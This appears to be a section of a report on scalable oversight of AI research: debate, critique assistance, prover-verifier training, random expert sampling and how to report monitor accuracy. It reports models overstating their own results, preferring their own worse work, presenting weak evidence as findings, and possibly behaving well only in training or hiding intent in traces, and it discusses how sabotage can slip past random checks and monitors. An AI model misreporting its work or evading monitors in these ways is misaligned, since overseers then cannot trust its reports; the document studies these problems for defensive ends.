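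The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Other studies have found that models rate their own writing and judgments above those of other models, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that real differences in quality may explain part of this. That explanation doesn't fit Epoch's result, since the human work was better. An organisation with different standards might have graded some of the work differently, but by Epoch's standards, someone who asked the models to choose between their own work and an employee's would have got the worse version.

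Models' accounts of their own results can also be too favourable. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models had thousands of dollars to spend on computing and had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. The researchers could check those claims against a measured score, which is not available in much research.

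Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied that harder case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and further credit for experiments. It also had access to the web, but couldn't look up the papers' findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

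The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that the agent's choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and that its conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. It had tested its ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as substantial findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. The writing was also so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

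The authors who reviewed the papers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, though Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now several versions old, so the study can't show how often today's models would fail. It does show that judging this kind of result can take experts days, even when the paper states its conclusions.

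### Debate

Researchers have proposed several ways to help an overseer judge work that is too hard to check unaided. One is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, or one attacks an argument and the other defends it, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that judging a dispute about one point is easier than checking the whole argument.

Suppose a model gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The defender states what the first 500 steps establish. If the challenger accepts this, the error must be in the second half, and if the challenger disputes it, the error is in the first. They then split that half in the same way. Ten rounds are enough to reach a single step, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the judge only has to check that step.

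This works only if the challenger can tell which half contains the error and the judge can check the final step. Suppose the disagreement comes down to whether a drug's dose limit is 5 or 3 mg per kg. A judge who doesn't know the limit and has no reliable source can only go by which debater sounds more convincing. If both debaters wrongly believe the limit is 5 mg per kg, neither will challenge it.

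Yeadon and colleagues used a form of debate to label their physics solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for the first false step in each solution, GPT-5.5 challenged its verdict, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solution separately, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing all of this. The table compares how often these final verdicts matched the physicists' labels with how often human annotators matched one another in an earlier pilot.

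| | Debate and physicists | Pairs of human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether there was an error | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Named the same first false step | 51.4% | 43.4% |

The debating models agreed with people roughly as well as people agreed with one another. The comparison is loose because the pilot covered only 18 solutions, on different problems. The pilot also doesn't show that debate helps a weak judge, because Claude was both a debater and the judge, and the models had the reference answer. The researchers didn't compare the debate with a single reading by the same models, so the debate may have added little.

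The evidence on people who lack the necessary knowledge is less encouraging. When Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed high-school graduates arguments for and against answers to engineering exam questions, the graduates still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Help from a critic

In critique assistance, a model points out possible faults and a person decides which are real. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need this kind of help once a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty.

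The benefit depends on the person as well as the critic. Suppose a reader catches 40% of errors alone. A critic points out 70% of errors, and the reader recognises 80% of its valid objections as valid. If the critic's successes are independent of the reader's, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 74%

A reader who can't judge the objections might accept them all. This would raise the share of errors caught to 82%, but the reader would also reject all the sound work that the critic had objected to.

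Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence that models can find serious problems in real research that models have produced. They told their agent to get reviews of its drafts from another copy of the model and from outside AI tools. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that human experts later found.

The experts rejected both papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. To measure how well the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones, researchers would also have to give it papers that experts consider good.

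The criticism didn't improve the research much either. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing findings, and it kept working in unpromising directions. It had given up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. Yet it finished each project with more than half of its model budget unspent. An overseer who saw only that the agent had answered every review might have thought the problems were solved.

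### Training a model to be easier to check

A developer can also train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can judge correctly. In a simple version, the prover's reward is

y × v

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and v is the verifier's confidence that it is right. A clear solution that convinces the verifier with v = 0.9 earns more than an equally correct but convoluted one with v = 0.4, and a wrong answer earns nothing. To keep the verifier alert, the developer also trains a prover to mislead it, with the reward (1 − y) × v, and then trains the verifier on solutions of both kinds.

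Without the factor y, the prover would earn its reward by convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. But the developer has to know the right answers to calculate y, so this training is possible only on problems that someone can already check. The developer has to hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to expert-level work.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to write proofs from a grader's scores, is a partial test of this idea, but its grader was not a weaker model. Its olympiad results therefore don't show that the proofs became easier for a weaker reader to check. Anwar and colleagues trained for more informative traces, which helped a monitor catch far more faulty programs, but the monitor still missed most of them.

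AISI's report *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, describes most methods of training models for oversight as early-stage. Many of the experts consulted for the report thought these methods could, with enough effort, become central to oversight as traces become less informative. They disagreed about whether the training would carry over to real use, since a model might learn to behave well only in training.

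Rewarding a model for valid steps in its trace could also make its intent harder to detect, because the model may learn to write steps that look good but reflect its decisions less faithfully. Korbak and colleagues nevertheless think that this kind of training might make models safer and let people supervise work that is hard to evaluate. A developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in the model's behaviour. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also allows that training the trace might be the right choice even if it makes monitoring harder.

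One compromise is to leave the trace alone and train only the explanation that comes with the answer. This reduces the pressure on the trace to look good but may not remove it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network usually writes both, so a model that learns to make its explanations look good may start to do the same in its traces.

### Non-experts supervise, experts grade

Researchers can test any of these methods on a task that experts can grade. Non-experts supervise a model on the task, and experts then grade the results. The non-experts stand in for future overseers whose models know more than they do. This is a way to study scalable oversight, which the AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes as assessing AI on tasks where a lack of expertise, money or time limits what human evaluators can do.

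A useful summary of such a test is the share of the gap between non-experts and experts that the help closes:

(accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (expert accuracy − accuracy without help)

In the test on engineering exam questions, people were right 53.8% of the time when they saw only the answer and 60.4% when they also saw the trace. If we treat the answer key as an expert who is always right, seeing the trace closed about 14% (6.6/46.2) of the gap between these people and an expert. Arguments for and against the answer helped as much as the trace did. With 25 people in each group, the true effect of the trace could easily be zero.

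Models can replace the non-experts, which makes much larger tests possible. Guan and colleagues had a weak model monitor a strong agent, and the monitor did better with more computing time for its own reasoning. Access to the agent's trace also helped, and it increased the benefit of the extra computing time. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's new reasoning helped too. These results are encouraging for finding misconduct, which was the study's main focus, but they may not carry over to judging correctness, since a monitor can't make up for a missing fact by thinking longer.

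The experts who grade such tests also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 where the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Experts with more time and a direct interest in the question, like the authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, can probably do better, but few such people exist for any given question.

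### What a random expert check can show

An organisation that can't afford to have experts check everything can have them check a random sample. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. Each randomly chosen answer has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that 60 checks find at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

This assumes that the experts recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, each check has a 2.5% chance of finding an error, and the chance of finding at least one in 60 checks falls to 1 − 0.975⁶⁰, or about 78%. The errors don't have to be independent, as long as the choice of answers is random.

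The same 60 checks are much less useful when errors are rare.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Random checks therefore defend well against frequent honest mistakes but poorly against a single act of sabotage. They still help against a dishonest model if the organisation chooses the sample after the model has finished, because the model then has no way to limit careful work to the answers that will be checked.

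If the experts find no errors in 60 answers, the organisation can be fairly confident that less than about 5% of the batch is wrong. If they find three, their best estimate is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Either way, they don't learn whether a particular unchecked answer is right. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the experts find and correct three, 47 errors remain among the 940 unchecked answers, an error rate that is still 5%.

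The result also applies only to that batch. A new version of the model, or harder questions, would require a new sample.

A monitor can help experts find more errors with the same number of checks. If 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong, a monitor as good as Fable 5 was in the physics study would flag about 73 answers, and 36 of those would be wrong. If the experts checked every flagged answer and a random 60 of the others, they would find about 37 errors in 133 checks. If they chose all 133 answers at random, they would find about seven.

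The 60 random checks would find only about one of those 37 errors, but they are still worth doing because they would be the organisation's only direct evidence of how many errors the monitor was missing. About 1.5% of the answers the monitor passed would be wrong, so the experts would need to check about 200 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Checking sixty answers may be quick when they are short. If each answer is a research paper that takes an expert two days to review, checking all sixty takes 120 working days. This is another reason to ask models for certificates or formal proofs wherever the work allows it, and to reserve expert review for the rest.

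### What to report about a monitor

A monitor that will have no reference answer in use should be tested without one. The physics monitors scored much higher with a certified answer, mostly because they could compare the model's conclusion with the certified one. A developer who published only the higher score would mislead readers about how well the monitor would do on new research, where nobody has the answer yet. It's fine to report both scores, with a simple baseline such as flagging every answer that differs from the reference.

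Developers should also report separate results for traces that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, because a combined figure depends as much on the mix of cases as on the monitor. When given the certified answer, the physics monitors flagged about 95% of the 83 solutions with wrong answers but only about 44% of the 24 with a right answer and a false step, which combines to about 84%. If the two counts had been swapped, the same monitors would have flagged about 55% overall.

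Li and colleagues propose a standard for stating what such a test supports. Under this standard, anyone making a claim about oversight states the property the monitor is meant to detect, the material it had access to, and the links in the argument from the evidence to the claim. They label each link as supported, unsupported or assumed, and then classify the conclusion as "licensed", "conditionally licensed" or "not licensed".

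Suppose a company wants to use the physics study to claim that Fable 5 can check the reasoning in its engineers' AI-written calculations. The property is validity, and the material in the study was the problem and a numbered solution that the model wrote on request. The links might look like this.

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 detects false steps better than chance without a reference answer | Supported | Balanced accuracy of 0.844 on 237 physics solutions |
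| It detects them when the final answer is right | Unsupported | It caught at most half of 24 such solutions |
| It does as well on raw traces as on tidy numbered steps | Assumed | The study tested only numbered steps |
| It does as well on engineering as on physics | Assumed | The study included only physics |

The claim as it stands is not justified, because it also covers calculations that reach the right answer through false steps. A narrower claim, that Fable 5 can find many of the calculations with wrong answers, would be justified if the two assumptions hold. The company could test them by having its engineers check a random sample of the calculations. It wouldn't need to show that the written steps match the model's internal computation, because a calculation can be valid however the model arrived at it. That match might matter a great deal for a claim about the model's intentions.

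Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results, with their methods and limitations, in the documentation for each model. They also warn that a monitor's accuracy isn't enough to show that it will prevent harm, and suggest that testers try to evade it. A comparable test for correctness would include the errors that monitors and people tend to miss, such as omitted steps, false premises and mistakes the monitor itself would make.
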